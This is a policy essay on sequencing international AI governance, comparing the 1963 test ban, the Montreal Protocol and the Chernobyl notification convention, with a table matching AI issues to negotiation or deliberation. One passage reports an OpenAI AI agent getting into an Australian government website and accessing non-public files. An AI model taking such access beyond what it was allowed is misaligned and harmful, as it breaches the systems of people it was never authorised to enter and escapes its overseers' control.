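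China joined that dialogue but publicly favours a wider forum. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form exclusive technology groups and told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. His criticism was apparently aimed at the United States, but developing countries could make the same criticism of an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

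Other governments have tried the reverse order, with willing countries starting without the leading developers. On 21 September Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint statement that 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they want mandatory safety tests before companies deploy a model, independent evaluators with enough access, and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold, which the statement does not define.

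Whichever group begins needs others to follow. The 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests began with only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They had failed for years to agree on a complete ban, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. That July they settled for banning only tests they could detect from outside each other's territory, and finished the text in less than two weeks. More than 100 other governments signed within months.

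Nearly all of those governments had no nuclear tests to give up. France and China, the two countries for which the ban would have mattered most, refused to join. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere the next year and kept testing there until 1980, while France did so until 1974. The founders had also given themselves a veto over amendments. In 1991, many parties wanted to extend the treaty to underground tests, but American opposition was enough to stop them.

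An AI agreement between the United States and China could attract signatures just as quickly, and they would be equally weak evidence of success. Much would depend on the countries next closest to the frontier, which might see the agreement as a way to keep them behind, as France and China did in 1963. A small group would therefore do better to include these countries from the start or give them a reason to join. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested one at the Bridgetown summit, where he said that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, according to dpa-AFX. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with countries outside it. But its supporters included the United States, which was the largest market for CFCs. The United States is unlikely to help close markets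 to its own AI companies.

### No binding treaty

Two separate arguments lead to the conclusion that governments should not negotiate a binding treaty, and either would be enough:

1. National rules and voluntary commitments can control the risks.
2. Even if they cannot, a binding limit would cost the leading country its lead.

The American government uses both. In September 2025 Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He took the same position a year later, telling the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other countries should do the same, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United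 States was ahead of China "by a lot" and described the competition as one with a winner. Russia's position partly overlaps with the American one. The Russian delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with international dialogue limited to governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the Council meeting.

National measures can be much faster than a treaty. Fortune (2026) reports that American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged its capabilities similar. No international body could have acted on these models within weeks.

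But a government acts mainly for its own public. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister said an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Business Times. Australian law does not apply to the California laboratories where OpenAI designs its tests. Many governments also have little capacity to respond to AI incidents. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said high-income countries have about 500 response teams and low-income countries have only six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

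Before the 1963 treaty, rival nuclear powers voluntarily paused testing for almost three years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated, without any binding agreement. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb the next day. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since the treaty entered into force. The treaty's legal form cannot fully explain this, because any party may withdraw on three months' notice, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both superpowers new reasons for restraint. But a party that wanted to test openly would have had to announce it three months ahead, which would have given the others time to react. Voluntary commitments on AI rarely include such a notice requirement.

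The argument that a country would lose its lead is strong when limits bind only that country, but weaker when they also bind its rival. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and both sides stop all development for six months. The Americans are still eight months ahead when work resumes. They lose ground if the Chinese side cheats, or if the halt covers only large training runs and the Chinese companies catch up by other means. A deliberative body could help with both problems, since the first depends on verification and the second on what the rule covers.

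A third problem would remain even under a perfect agreement. If the American government expects its lead to grow because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, it would give up that larger lead by agreeing to a halt. Better inspections cannot prevent that loss. Only a greater fear of the technology, or something valuable in return, could outweigh it.

### The calls to pace AI development

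The 1,224 employees of AI companies who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 also argue from competition but reach the opposite conclusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. The letter says that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

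The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of development, which it says the world lacks. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses this distinction and would himself go somewhat further. On sequence, the letter belongs with "deliberate first", except that the preparation it calls for is partly engineering. A government that opposes any slowdown could consistently support this work, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban could take part in the seismologists' group. But it could also fear that the tools would make a slowdown more likely.

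In September, Amodei went further and proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. The news agency ANI summarised his plan as independent evaluators working inside the companies, then coordination across the industry, then global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported slowing down, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. This plan is faster than any treaty because companies can start on the first step immediately. But rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law unless a government permits it, and a slowdown also protects the companies that are already ahead. Outsiders therefore have reason to want governments involved before the companies choose the terms.

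Amodei made a narrower proposal at the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted limited agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states evaluate frontier models. He also called for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Governments could take up these proposals at different times, since a ban on a particular use does not have to wait for agreement on how to test models.

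### Negotiating and deliberating in parallel

Over a period of ten weeks, Guterres said that a summit needs proper preparation, that the most capable countries should agree on guardrails, and that all countries should have a framework within a year. These statements are compatible if they concern different questions. Governments could negotiate the questions that are ready and deliberate on the rest.

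The standard legal form for agreeing on general duties first and details later is the framework convention, which also creates institutions and leaves governments to add detailed protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol are an example. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as already moving on three levels at once, through coalitions of like-minded states, the American-Chinese arrangement on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. But nobody has decided which level should handle which question.

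A question is ready for negotiation if governments already agree on the aim, the relevant facts change slowly, and the parties can recognise a violation. Few AI questions meet all three conditions, but some come much closer than others.

| Question | Suitable track | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Negotiation | A 1972 treaty already bans the weapons, so governments would mainly have to settle what developers must do |
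| Human control over the launch of nuclear weapons | Negotiation among nuclear-armed states | The United States and China have endorsed the principle |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents | Negotiation on contacts and time limits, deliberation on what counts as serious | Governments can name a contact now but have no common definition |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Deliberation | Methods change quickly, and governments do not share one |
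| Notice of large training runs, or limits on them | Deliberation, with trial inspections | Proposed limits still differ widely, and inspectors have not tried most methods |
| What to do when a model crosses a threshold | Deliberation | The answer depends on the tests and thresholds |

Even the first two would have weaknesses. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, and a ban on using AI for such weapons would be at least as hard to verify. Outsiders also cannot easily see how much a country's nuclear command relies on AI.

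Incident reporting may be the best place to begin, and there is a close precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Experts drafted it in about four weeks, helped by non-binding guidelines the Agency had published the year before. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, governments that already have a draft will make better use of a crisis.

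The Chernobyl convention also shows the drawback of leaving a definition open. States must report accidents that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another country, but the convention doesn't define this phrase, so each government decides for itself which accidents qualify. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Negotiators could start with a short list of clear cases, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's computers, and let a technical group extend it every few months.

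Parallel tracks would create their own problems. Small delegations would have to send the same few people to both. A reluctant government could call every difficult question unready and keep it in the deliberative track for years. Most developing countries want access to computing power more than an agreement on safety, and they might refuse a quick safety agreement if access stayed in the slower track. As in the talks on marine life, governments could reduce the last two problems with a package that includes access and a set date for negotiating the remaining questions.

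The first agreement should also be able to take effect without waiting for later ones. The ozone convention did not depend on the Montreal Protocol, but the pandemic agreement could not open for signature without its annex. If a duty to report AI incidents had to wait for agreement on training limits, any government that opposed the limits could also delay the reports. The United States opposes such limits but has already agreed to set up an incident channel with China.
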